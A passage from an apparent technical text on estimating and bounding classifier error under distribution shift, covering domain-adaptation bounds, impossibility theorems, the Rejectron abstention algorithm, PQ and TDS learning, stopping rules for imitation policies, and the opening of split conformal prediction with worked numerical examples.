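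Importance weighting also fails when the correct answers for the same inputs change, and the inputs alone may not reveal this. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. They simulated two changes that both lower customers' recorded activity. In the first, customers really do listen less, and inactive customers are more likely to cancel. In the second, a failed join between tables in the data pipeline sets the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, although their behaviour hasn't changed. Zero recorded activity then no longer indicates the same risk of cancelling, which is a concept shift in the recorded data.

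They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1, and compared the estimates with the true score. One alternative to importance weighting was optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a similar labelled old one and assumes the old label still applies. The table gives the average error over 30 random draws.

| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
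|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when its assumption held. In the other two cases it did worse than assuming that the old score still applied. These results come from one model with artificial faults, so their sizes are only illustrative. But hospitals have similar faults, for example when a software update redefines a variable. Leest and colleagues suggest monitoring the pipeline, so that engineers know which fields broke and can reproduce the fault on old labelled data. They report that treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates.

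### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that holds even if the deployment inputs never occur under P and the correct answers have changed. For every classifier h in a class H,

error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

An ordinary hold-out test measures the error under P. For the divergence term, take any two classifiers in H. They disagree on some share of the inputs from P and some share of the inputs from Q, and ½·d(P, Q) is the largest gap between those shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates under P and Q that any single classifier in H achieves.

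The proof uses the best joint classifier, h*. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The error of h under Q is therefore at most the error of h* under Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree under Q. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate under P by at most ½·d(P, Q). Whenever the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate under P is at most the sum of their error rates under P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the error rates of h* under P and Q.

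Suppose the review classifier errs on 8% of book reviews and the divergence term is 10 points. If the best joint classifier errs on 9% of book reviews and 11% of kitchen reviews, λ is 20 points. The bound on the error for kitchen reviews is then 38%. The actual error might be much lower, say 12%, because the bound allows for the worst case at every step.

A simpler bound for covariate shift uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For the message filter, this distance is 19 points, the growth in unusual messages, so the error rate under Q is at most 2% + 19%, or 21%. But for arbitrary distributions, no finite sample gives a reliable estimate of the distance. Ben-David and colleagues consider only events that are sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. An operator can estimate the divergence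 over these events from unlabelled samples, and the sample size needed depends on the VC dimension.

Training a classifier to tell the two unlabelled samples apart gives a rough estimate of the divergence. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2, the maximum, if it makes no mistakes. If it errs on 10% of each sample, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1), or 1.6. The theorem adds half the divergence to its error bound, which in this case is 80 percentage points. This procedure tends to underestimate the theorem's divergence, while a valid guarantee requires an upper estimate, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers.

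They tested the theory on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics, with clothing always as the deployment category. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive. The classifiers were linear and used the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs. The bound was useless as a numerical guarantee. With books or DVDs as the training category, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. They also left out the theorem's allowance for sampling error, which comes to about 970 percentage points for a VC dimension of 1,601, 5,000 unlabelled reviews per category and 95% confidence. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 420 million reviews from each category.

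The bound was more useful for comparisons. Error on clothing was higher when the training category was more distant. When labelled reviews from another category were mixed with some labelled clothing reviews, the mixing weight that minimised the bound gave a low error in practice. For values close to those in the review data, the theory implies that once the developer has about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews, it is best to ignore the other category entirely, even if it has an unlimited supply of reviews.

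A large divergence doesn't prove that the error is high, since the bound is only an upper limit. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that a mismatch can even be necessary for learning, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, some tasks can be learned efficiently from examples of a different distribution but not from examples of the deployment distribution. The constructions are artificial, with answers to the hard cases encoded in the training examples.

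The more serious difficulty is that calculating λ requires the best joint classifier's error rate under Q, which can't be measured without labels from Q. A developer with enough of those labels wouldn't need the bound. For reviews, Ben-David and colleagues argue that λ is negligible because one classifier, with positive weights for words of praise and negative weights for words of complaint, should work for every product. This is plausible, but it relies on knowledge of how people write reviews, and unlabelled reviews can't confirm it. For example, "predictable" is a complaint about a novel but praise for an oven. If many words switched between praise and complaint like this, no single set of weights would suit both categories, and λ would be large. A richer class of classifiers could lower λ by using the surrounding words to tell a novel from an oven, but it could also tell the two samples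 apart more easily, which raises the divergence.

The bound holds for every classifier in H at once. A developer who retunes the review classifier within H therefore has to remeasure its error on book reviews, but the divergence and λ stay the same. These quantities all describe distributions, so the guarantee covers future kitchen reviews, not just the batch the developer used to estimate the divergence.

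### Why no method can do without further assumptions

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that both extra terms are needed, even when the correct answers are known not to have changed (covariate shift). If only the divergence or only λ is small, successful learning is not guaranteed for any algorithm that receives labelled inputs from P and only unlabelled inputs from Q.

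One of their constructions places 2,000 points on a line and uses classifiers that answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. The 1,000 odd-numbered points are the training inputs, each equally likely under P, and their correct answer is always "no". The 1,000 even-numbered points are the deployment inputs, and their correct answer is always "yes". Two threshold classifiers disagree only on the points between their thresholds. The share of odd points in any such stretch differs from the share of even points by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds because each point has one fixed answer, and each distribution has a threshold that classifies it perfectly. But a classifier that learns from the odd points to answer "no" is wrong on at least 99.9% of the even points, and λ is 99.9%.

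No other algorithm would do better, because there could be a second task with the same points in which the correct answer for the even points is "no". The learner receives the same data in both tasks, labelled odd points and unlabelled even points, so each answer it gives for an even point is right in one task and wrong in the other. Its error rates on these points in the two tasks therefore add up to 100%, and in at least one task it errs at least half the time.

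A small λ is not enough either. Suppose all training inputs lie below 0.3 on the line and have the answer "yes", while all deployment inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Thresholds at 0.4 and 0.7 both fit the training data perfectly but give opposite answers on every deployment input. Either threshold could be correct on both distributions, which would make λ zero, but the data do not show which one is. Reweighting the training data doesn't solve the problem, because *Impossibility Theorems* also gives pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly reduces the error in one and greatly increases it in the other.

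In these examples P and Q have no inputs in common, but the result is the same if every deployment input has a tiny probability under P. Importance weighting would then work in principle, but only with a sample large enough to contain those rare inputs. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related and with a perfect classifier for Q in a small class. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, as with reviews, the same input will rarely appear in both samples. Almost any pattern of labels is then compatible with covariate shift, so assuming covariate shift adds little unless similar inputs also tend to have similar labels.

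Ben-David and Urner also show that, in some settings, most of the large sample can be unlabelled inputs from Q, and the number of labelled examples needed is the usual one, which depends on the VC dimension. Unlabelled test inputs can thus provably help under shift, although they make no fundamental difference in the worst case when nothing shifts.

Another way around the impossibility results is to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, as the Rejectron algorithm does. A learner can also reject the new distribution as a whole. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) studies learners that must accept if the inputs have not shifted, but may otherwise decline when they can't certify a low error. When a learner accepts, its guarantee still includes λ, because the unlabelled inputs give no information about λ.

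Stavropoulos shows that bounds of this type need not include the training error. For each classifier f in the class, the learner compares how often its own answers differ from f's on the deployment inputs with how often f is wrong on the training data. If the first rate never exceeds the second by more than a small amount, the learner's error under Q is at most λ plus that amount, because the comparison covers the best joint classifier, whose two error rates add up to λ. In general, a learner can reduce the excess to roughly the divergence between the two sets of inputs. With the figures from the review example, this would lower the guarantee from 38% to about 30%. However, the learner has to be trained for this property, and just measuring the divergence can be computationally intractable, even for simple classes.

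### Confidence and disagreement in neural networks

Neural networks can fit so many patterns that bounds for a whole class of networks are of little practical use. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the accuracy of a single network. In 2022, Garg and others proposed using its confidence scores. If the message filter errs on 2% of the labelled test messages, the operator finds the confidence threshold that 2% of those messages fall below. The estimated error rate on new messages is the share that fall below the same threshold. The calculation takes little computation and applies directly to the current batch. The estimate applies to later messages only if they come from the same distribution as that batch, and any retuning that changes the scores requires a new threshold.

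The method relies on the network being less confident when it is more often wrong. Suppose the filter is highly confident about all the unusual messages, including the half it gets wrong. Then only ordinary test messages fall below the threshold. When ordinary messages drop from 99% to 80% of traffic, the share below the threshold, which is the estimated error rate, falls from 2% to 1.6%, while the true error rate rises to 11%.

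Rosenfeld and Garg's method (2023) is designed to give an upper bound on the error rate rather than a best guess. It trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the first on labelled inputs from P and to disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled inputs from Q. Suppose the critic disagrees with the filter on 1% of old messages and 15% of new ones, a rise of 14 points. The filter's error rate is 2% on old messages and unknown on new ones. If it has risen by no more than 14 points, it is now at most 16%, plus a margin for sampling. In the example the true rise is 9 points, so the bound holds.

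This avoids searching over all pairs of classifiers, because one of the two is always the network in use. It also replaces λ with the assumption that the critic's new disagreement with the network is at least as large as that of the true labels. A developer may find this assumption easier to judge than λ, but still cannot verify it without labels. In the example with odd and even points, a threshold critic's new disagreement is at most 0.1 percentage points, while the filter's error rises by about 100. A critic that could memorise individual points would match the full rise, but it would disagree just as much in the harmless version of the task, where the bound would be far too high. The developer also has to retrain the critic whenever the filter changes, because the possible disagreement depends on the filter.

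### Telling the kinds of shift apart

Label shift makes accuracy easier to estimate because only one number is unknown, which in the epidemic example is the share of people infected. The classifier in that example flags 70% of infected people and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. If it flags 29.2% of a new batch, the infected share q must satisfy 0.70q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.292, so q is 40% and the accuracy is 86.8%. Volpi and colleagues use a similar estimator, which estimates the table of predicted and correct answers for each batch of 100 cases.

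The same 29.2% could have another cause. Perhaps 5% of people are infected, as before, but hay fever now gives many healthy people similar symptoms. The classifier would then wrongly flag 27% of healthy people, and its accuracy would be 73%. The share of flagged people does not distinguish the two situations, though other features of the inputs might if someone knows to look for them.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, measure both kinds of shift in one framework. They point out that the usual definition of concept shift compares the labels for the same input under P and under Q, so it can't be applied to inputs that occur under only one of the distributions. They instead use optimal transport to pair training inputs with deployment inputs so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, with a small penalty term that makes the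 pairing unique. The average distance between paired inputs measures covariate shift, and the average difference between their labels measures concept shift.

In the example of odd and even points, each odd point is matched with an even neighbour, so the covariate shift is tiny. The matched points always have opposite answers, so the concept shift is as large as it can be. The example counts as pure covariate shift under the usual definition, but the actual problem is the concept shift, which this measure captures.

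Chen and Xia prove that the error under Q is at most the error under P plus a multiple of each shift. The multiples depend on the loss function and on how fast the model's output changes with its input. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which enzymes change state, then applied it to 120 other families. The bound was mostly just above the measured error, and the concept shift between families was large. The bound also followed the error closely on coloured handwritten digits. On PACS, a set of 9,991 images in different artistic styles, the bound was much too high, though it rose and fell with the error.

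Their estimates require labelled inputs from Q, so they can help explain why a model fails on a new distribution but don't replace the missing labels. Anyone who has such labels can also measure the error directly. For the message filter, labelling 500 random new messages would give a margin of about 2.8 points, the same as reweighting the 10,000 old ones, and would require no assumption about the kind of shift.

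## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs: the Rejectron algorithm

Labelling 500 recent messages takes little work, but operators may not be allowed to do it. An online platform might train its filter on public messages and run it on private ones, which privacy rules forbid anyone to read. A labelled sample of that size also measures the error rate without lowering it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that limits errors on Q, however much P and Q differ. It requires only labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, but the system must be allowed to abstain on some inputs, which then go to a person or a slower method.

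Two of their examples show how much test inputs can differ from training inputs. A model trained on lung scans from before 2019 has seen no cases of COVID-19. Spammers get explicit images past detectors by making obvious changes, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over them, whereas most research on adversarial inputs assumes changes too small to notice. Before this work, nobody had a guarantee for arbitrary training and test distributions P and Q, even for classifiers as simple as intervals on a line.

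### Why abstention and unlabelled inputs are both necessary

The filter discussed earlier blocks messages whose scores lie in some interval. Suppose the correct rule has this form too. The training data contain unwanted messages with scores from 40 to 60, and the nearest wanted messages score 30 and 70. The correct interval then starts between 30 and 40 and ends between 60 and 70. As with the thresholds in the impossibility results, the training data don't determine the correct answers in these two gaps, but a filter that abstains in both makes no mistakes.

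Deciding where to abstain is harder when the training data contain no unwanted messages. If all 10,000 training messages were wanted, the correct interval must lie in one of the 10,001 gaps between neighbouring scores or beyond the ends. Abstaining in every gap would prevent all mistakes, but new messages from P nearly always fall in gaps too, so the filter would answer almost nothing. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021; OOD means out-of-distribution) makes the same point about abstaining wherever the training data leave the answer open.

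Answering on every input is no better. A spammer who finds one message that gets through the filter can send it 10,000 times, and the filter misclassifies every copy, even if its error rate under P is only 0.01%.

The filter can solve this problem by using the unlabelled new messages. Suppose it abstains in every gap that holds more than 100 of the 10,000 new messages, and lets everything else through. It makes at most 100 mistakes, because the correct interval fits inside one gap. At most 99 gaps can hold that many messages, and together they usually contain about 1% of the messages from P. Each copy of the spammer's message looks normal, but the filter can detect thousands of copies in one gap. A rule fixed in advance can't target that gap, because the spammer may choose any of them.

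It also matters that the learner sees the whole batch of inputs at once. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a class as simple as intervals is impossible to learn when arbitrary inputs arrive one at a time and the learner must answer or abstain on each, even with immediate feedback.

### How the algorithm works

Rejectron applies the same idea to any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension d. It takes n labelled examples from P, n unlabelled deployment inputs and a tolerance ε.

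1. Train a classifier h on the labelled inputs in the usual way.
2. Search the same class for a rival that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining deployment inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment batch, reject every input on which the two give different answers, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. Answer with h wherever all the rivals found in step 3 agree with it, and abstain everywhere else.

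In the example without unwanted training messages, h lets everything through. Suppose one gap holds 800 of the 10,000 deployment messages, another holds 150, and no other gap holds more than 60. With ε at 1%, the first rival blocks the 800-message gap and the second blocks the 150-message gap. The best remaining rival disagrees with h on only 60 messages, or 0.6%, so the search stops. The filter classifies 9,050 messages and errs on at most 60 of them.

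The error limit holds because the correct classifier is a possible rival. It agrees with h on the training inputs, since both fit the labels perfectly. If the accepted inputs that h misclassifies made up more than a share ε of the batch, the correct classifier would disagree with h on all of them, and the search could not have stopped. The algorithm does not need to identify the correct classifier for the limit to hold.

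Rejectron rarely rejects inputs from P because the region it accepts is simple and contains all n training inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and a small number of classifiers defines the region. A region this simple that contains every training input is unlikely to exclude much of P, by a counting argument like the one behind ordinary learning bounds.

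The search in step 2 needs only an ordinary training method that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes. The developer builds an artificial data set in which each training input appears n + 1 times with h's answer, and each deployment input not yet rejected appears once with the opposite answer. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on this set is the best rival, because disagreeing with h on a single training input would add n + 1 mistakes, more than matching all the reversed answers could avoid.

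### What PQ learning promises

Goldwasser and colleagues call the task PQ learning. The rejection rate under P is the probability that the system abstains on a random input from P. The error rate under Q is the probability that it answers a random input from Q incorrectly. A PQ learner must keep the sum of these two rates below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any P and Q and any correct classifier in the class. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially.

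The guarantee limits errors under Q but rejections under P, because no learner can promise few rejections under Q. If all deployment inputs are of a type absent from training, abstaining on all of them may be the only safe option. Some limit on rejections is still necessary, since a system that always abstains never errs. Limiting rejections under P rules out that trivial solution and ensures that the system still answers most inputs from P.

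A limit under P also says something about Q. One can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and replacing it with a probability equal to the total variation distance between them. Therefore,

rejection rate under Q ≤ rejection rate under P + total variation distance.

In the earlier example, where unusual messages grew from 1% to 20% of traffic, the distance is 19 points, so a filter that rejects 0.1% of messages under P rejects at most 19.1% under Q. This bound can be far too pessimistic. No type of message is more than 20 times as common under Q as under P, so the rejection rate can grow at most twentyfold, to 2%. If P and Q have no inputs in common, both bounds allow the filter to reject everything under Q.

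The error rate under Q is a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones. A system that abstains on 90% of inputs and errs on 1% of all inputs gets one in ten of its answers wrong.

With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs, Rejectron keeps both the error rate under Q and the rejection rate under P to about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, this is 1%. When P equals Q, ordinary learning achieves d/n, which is 0.01%. Bringing √(d/n) down to 0.01% would take a billion labelled inputs. With the constants included, the theorem limits errors to about 20% and rejections to about 10%, with 95% confidence, while the ordinary learning bound for the same d and n is about 0.2%.

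Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on the order √(d/n) in general, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q. The interval example suggests why. With 10,000 training scores, an average gap contains about 0.01% of P. Suppose a spammer who knows these scores puts 100 messages into each of 100 gaps. Accepting all the messages risks 100 mistakes, or 1% of the batch, while rejecting all 100 gaps means rejecting 1% of P. Rejecting half the gaps means rejecting 0.5% of P and leaves an even chance of 100 mistakes. In each case, the expected error rate on the batch plus the share of P rejected stays near 1%, which is 1/√10,000.

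Kalai and Kanade avoid the slower rate by changing the objective. They charge 1 for each error and a fixed smaller cost α for each abstention. Their algorithm gives each deployment input a probability of abstaining, chosen to minimise the largest average cost that any classifier consistent with the training data could imply. This calculation uses only known quantities, and the expected cost per input is at most

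α × total variation distance + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

If an abstention counts as a tenth of an error and the distance is 19 points, the bound is 1.9% + 0.4%, or 2.3% of the loss from an error, for the same d and n. Without a shift, only the second term remains, and it shrinks at the fast rate. This improvement is possible because the objective doesn't separately limit rejections under P. It applies only to the average over random samples, and any high-probability bound must allow a loss of order α/√n.

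### Future inputs and fixed batches

PQ learning gives an inductive guarantee. An adversary may choose Q knowing P, the correct classifier, and the algorithm, but must do so before the training sample is drawn. The accepted region then applies to future inputs from Q as well as to the unlabelled ones the algorithm used.

The transductive version allows a stronger adversary. The learner first trains h, and a batch of n inputs is drawn from P. The adversary, who knows h, the training data and the batch, can replace any number of these inputs with anything they like. The learner then chooses which inputs to reject. Rejectron limits both the errors on the altered batch and the share of the original batch that falls in the rejected region, so it rejects few unaltered inputs, whatever the adversary did to the others.

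For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the limits on errors and rejections are each about 6%. When some classifier in the class is always right, the limit on errors holds with certainty, and only the limit on rejections depends on which examples happen to be drawn. The limit on rejections is roughly proportional to d/(nε), where ε is the error tolerance, so an operator can trade more rejections for fewer errors. Lowering ε to 1% raises the limit on rejections to about 35%.

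Neither guarantee automatically holds after the developer retunes the classifier. Rejectron compares other classifiers with a particular h, so the developer has to run it again when h changes. Goldwasser and colleagues offer a variant, URejectron, that doesn't use the labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many deployment inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they differ. Its guarantee covers every classifier in the class that fits the training labels perfectly, so a developer can swap one such classifier for another without recomputing the rejections. However, the search is harder, and URejectron may reject inputs unnecessarily.

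When traffic changes, the operator needs a new unlabelled sample. If the operator can already sample from several possible deployment distributions, one run can cover them all by using a mixture of their inputs and inputs from P. With k such distributions, the tolerance for the run has to be k + 1 times smaller.

Rejectron needs a batch of inputs, but systems that answer immediately can still use it. A platform could classify images as they arrive, then run Rejectron each night and send the rejected images to a moderator. Users may have seen some of them by then, but the platform can still take them down.

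### The experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on images of eight lowercase letters, with 56,000 training images, 7,000 of each letter. They made two deployment sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was new images of the lowercase letters. In the natural set, the other half was capitals of the same eight letters. In the adversarial set, the other half imitated a spammer who finds one misclassified image of each letter and makes 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

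The experiments used a simplified, one-round form of URejectron rather than Rejectron itself. It trains a second classifier to tell training images from deployment images and rejects the images that look most like deployment images. One letter classifier was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) with an error rate of 3.6% under P, and the other was a neural network with an error rate of 1.3%. Plots of the trade-off show that, at a suitable threshold, the method rejected few images from P and made few errors on the images it accepted from either deployment set.

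For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain using training data alone.

| Images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 21% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 46% | 0.8% |
| Half repeated errors | 24% | 77% |

The 77% is probably the error rate on the copies alone. It can hardly be the rate for the whole adversarial set, because half of that set was ordinary letters that SelectiveNet almost never got wrong. Either way, a method that decides what to reject before it has any deployment inputs can't defend against a repeated error. But SelectiveNet did very well on the capitals without deployment inputs, so the experiment demonstrates the value of unlabelled inputs only against an adversary. Thousands of nearly identical images are also unusually easy to detect, and the simplified method does not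 have Rejectron's guarantee.

### Objections and replies

The guarantee allows a system to reject nearly everything in deployment. The bound involving total variation distance limits rejections when P and Q overlap substantially, but a very flexible class can cause mass rejection even when they are identical. If a neural network can memorise its training data, another network in the same class can match it on that data and give the opposite answer on every new input. Rejectron would therefore reject every deployment input that does not also occur in the training data. This is consistent with the theory, because d is then so large that the bound on rejections exceeds 100%, but it leaves developers of large networks without a usable guarantee.

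The guarantee requires the same classifier to be correct in both training and deployment, which rules out concept shift. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for some tasks. Under US law, for example, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image. If the law changes, the guarantee no longer applies, and the system keeps giving the old answers because unlabelled inputs can't reveal a pure concept shift.

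The main theorem also assumes that some classifier in the class is always right. If the best one instead errs on up to 2% of inputs under both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate under Q and the rejection rate under P are both below √(0.02/8), or 5%. Rejectron comes close to this limit. The limit scales with the square root of the best classifier's error rate, so even a small error rate has a large effect, and halving the limit requires cutting that error rate to a quarter.

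Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is also NP-hard for many simple classes, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Kalai and Kanade reply that methods of this kind have proved useful with off-the-shelf classifiers such as neural networks, although the guarantee no longer holds if the training method fails to find the best rival.

Rejections may also fall unequally on groups of people. The definition of PQ learning sets no rejection limit for any group, so if a group makes up 5% of P, a system can reject every one of its members and still satisfy a 6% limit. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss software that infers gender from photographs of faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial versions were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because they were trained mostly on light-skinned ones. Abstaining on dark-skinned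 faces would replace wrong answers with a refusal of service. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or avoiding machine learning altogether, rather than using PQ learning.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole sample

Stavropoulos studies an accept-or-decline setting formally called testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. When some classifier in the class is always right, a learner that accepts must return a classifier whose error rate under Q is at most ε. The learner may reject the whole sample after even a slight shift. If it does, the operator has no classifier for the 80% of messages that are still ordinary.

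The model's appeal is that it can take less computation than Rejectron. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 2024 paper that aimed to avoid Rejectron's computationally demanding search. The 2024 paper gave efficient algorithms for halfspaces, which are classifiers that divide the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. These algorithms work for any Q, but the training inputs must follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian.

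They are less practical when no halfspace fits the labels perfectly. For that case, Stavropoulos cites a running time of roughly the number of input features raised to the power 1/ε², so the exponent is 100 when ε = 10%. He also notes that the standard guarantee allows about three times the error of the best classifier even when nothing has shifted.

A PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner. The operator runs it, counts the rejected deployment inputs, and rejects the whole sample if there are too many. Klivans and colleagues prove that, conversely, a TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into a PQ learner.

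If the TDS learner accepts the sample, its classifier can be used as it is. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between P and Q. Suppose it uses 1,000 deployment inputs at a time and accepts 99% of samples from P but only 50% of samples from Q. If the inputs in a sample from P are replaced one by one with inputs from Q, the acceptance rate falls by 49 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.049 points or more. With the other 999 inputs held at suitable values, the learner's decision is a very weak test of whether a single input came from P or Q.

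Klivans and colleagues use the weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. Where nearly all inputs come from Q, the system abstains. Where nearly all come from P, the system can give any answer, since few deployment inputs fall there. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner accepts, and the system uses the classifier it returns. Standard boosting, which combines many weak tests into a strong one, doesn't work here because it changes the distributions, and the TDS learner may then accept and return a classifier that is accurate only for the changed distributions.

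Earlier work had shown that PQ learning is computationally hard even for halfspaces, so this equivalence means that TDS learning without assumptions about P is hard too. An efficient method would also solve problems that have been open for decades, such as efficiently learning a region bounded by two halfspaces. The conversion does not apply to the algorithms for Gaussian training data, because a Gaussian restricted to a region is no longer Gaussian.

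Klivans and colleagues also avoid the difficulty for halfspaces. Before any deployment inputs arrive, the learner may request the correct answer to any input it constructs. It uses the answers to random queries to estimate the direction of the boundary, then answers only on inputs far enough from the boundary that the remaining uncertainty cannot change the answer. It rescales the training inputs it has not yet covered and repeats the process until few remain. With high probability, every answer the system gives is correct, whatever Q is. The method is hard to apply in practice because someone has to label the constructed inputs, and an arbitrary combination of pixel values or laboratory results may have no correct answer.

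### Stopping partway through a task

A driving system makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert in such tasks. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the expert's situations in the deployment environment. For example, a company may have full data from its own cars in one city and only dashcam footage from another. The learner has to produce a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a rule for when to stop. The resulting system should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the deployment environment it should perform almost as well as the expert until it stops.

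Running Rejectron separately at every step would work, but because a fatal mistake could occur at any step, the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps, a factor of 10,000 for 100 steps. SeqRejectron, proposed by Goel and colleagues, checks whole sequences of steps instead. It picks one policy that fits all the expert's recorded actions, and a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. The system follows the first policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

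A small set of validators is enough. If the expert's policy and 99 validators were drawn at random from the same pool of candidates, each of the 100 would be equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in use on any journey. The chance that the expert disagrees strictly before all the validators would then be at most 1%. The expert's policy is not drawn at random, but a result from game theory shows that some way of choosing validators works equally well against every candidate. The number of validators depends on the tolerance, not on the length of the journey. The guarantee assumes a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and experts who always act the same way in the same situation. Under these assumptions, both the stopping rate and the extra loss (relative to the largest possible loss on a journey) shrink like √(log(number of candidates)/n), where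 n is the number of recordings of each kind.

The guarantee and the number of labelled recordings it requires both depend on assumptions about the expert. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the validators' disagreements have to accumulate before the system stops. The number of recordings needed for a tolerance ε then grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, and the best known method may need as many as 1/ε⁵. At a 10% tolerance, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 100,000 recordings, compared with 100 for a consistent expert. If the expert's policy is not among the candidates and the closest one deviates from it on 1% of journeys, the guarantee weakens to around 10%.

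Stopping can be dangerous in itself, for instance on a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a system that hands control to the expert when it stops, and they bound the cost of the whole journey, so the system can't save its own record by handing over a car that is about to crash. (A learner that keeps updating in deployment could also ask the expert for help and learn from the answer.)

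They tried this version in Lunar Lander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft, with 30 labelled flights in calm air and 30 unlabelled flights in wind with a stronger initial push. Over 20 trials, they varied the limit on disagreement above which the system handed over. As they raised the limit, handovers fell quickly to almost none in calm air and much more slowly in wind. The experiment used three validators picked by a heuristic rather than by the method in the proofs, so it supports the idea of stopping on disagreement but does not test the guarantee.

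## Prediction sets on changing data: conformal methods

A system can return several possible answers instead of abstaining. A model might answer a multiple-choice question with "B or C". A safety classifier, which judges whether a prompt to a language model is harmful, might return both "harmful" and "harmless" when its prediction is uncertain, so that a person decides. Conformal prediction chooses these sets of answers so that they contain the correct one with a stated probability, such as 90%, called the coverage.

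Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method from the 1990s onwards. It works with any model and any distribution, as long as the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from P are exchangeable, but messages from before and after a change in traffic are not.

### Setting the threshold

The split form, also called inductive conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. To get 90% coverage, the developer takes three steps.

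1. Give each calibration example a score for how badly its correct answer fits the model's output, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration questions, and the three largest scores are 0.66, 0.71 and 0.93. The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.71. The model gives the four answers to a new question probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%. Their scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so the set contains the first two answers. With only eight calibration questions, the rule would require the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to contain every answer.

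The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the questions are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new question's score, computed with its correct answer, is equally likely to be in any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. It is at or below the 18th smallest old score exactly when it is among the 18 smallest of the 20, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof for any number n of old questions. Coverage is at least 90% and, without ties, at most 90% + 1/(n + 1).

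The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. A poor model has higher scores on the calibration set, so the threshold rises and the prediction sets get larger. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so once the developer has fixed the threshold, coverage on future inputs may be somewhat higher or lower. With 1,000 calibration examples, it will usually be between 88% and 92%.

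### The full method and the two meanings of "transductive"

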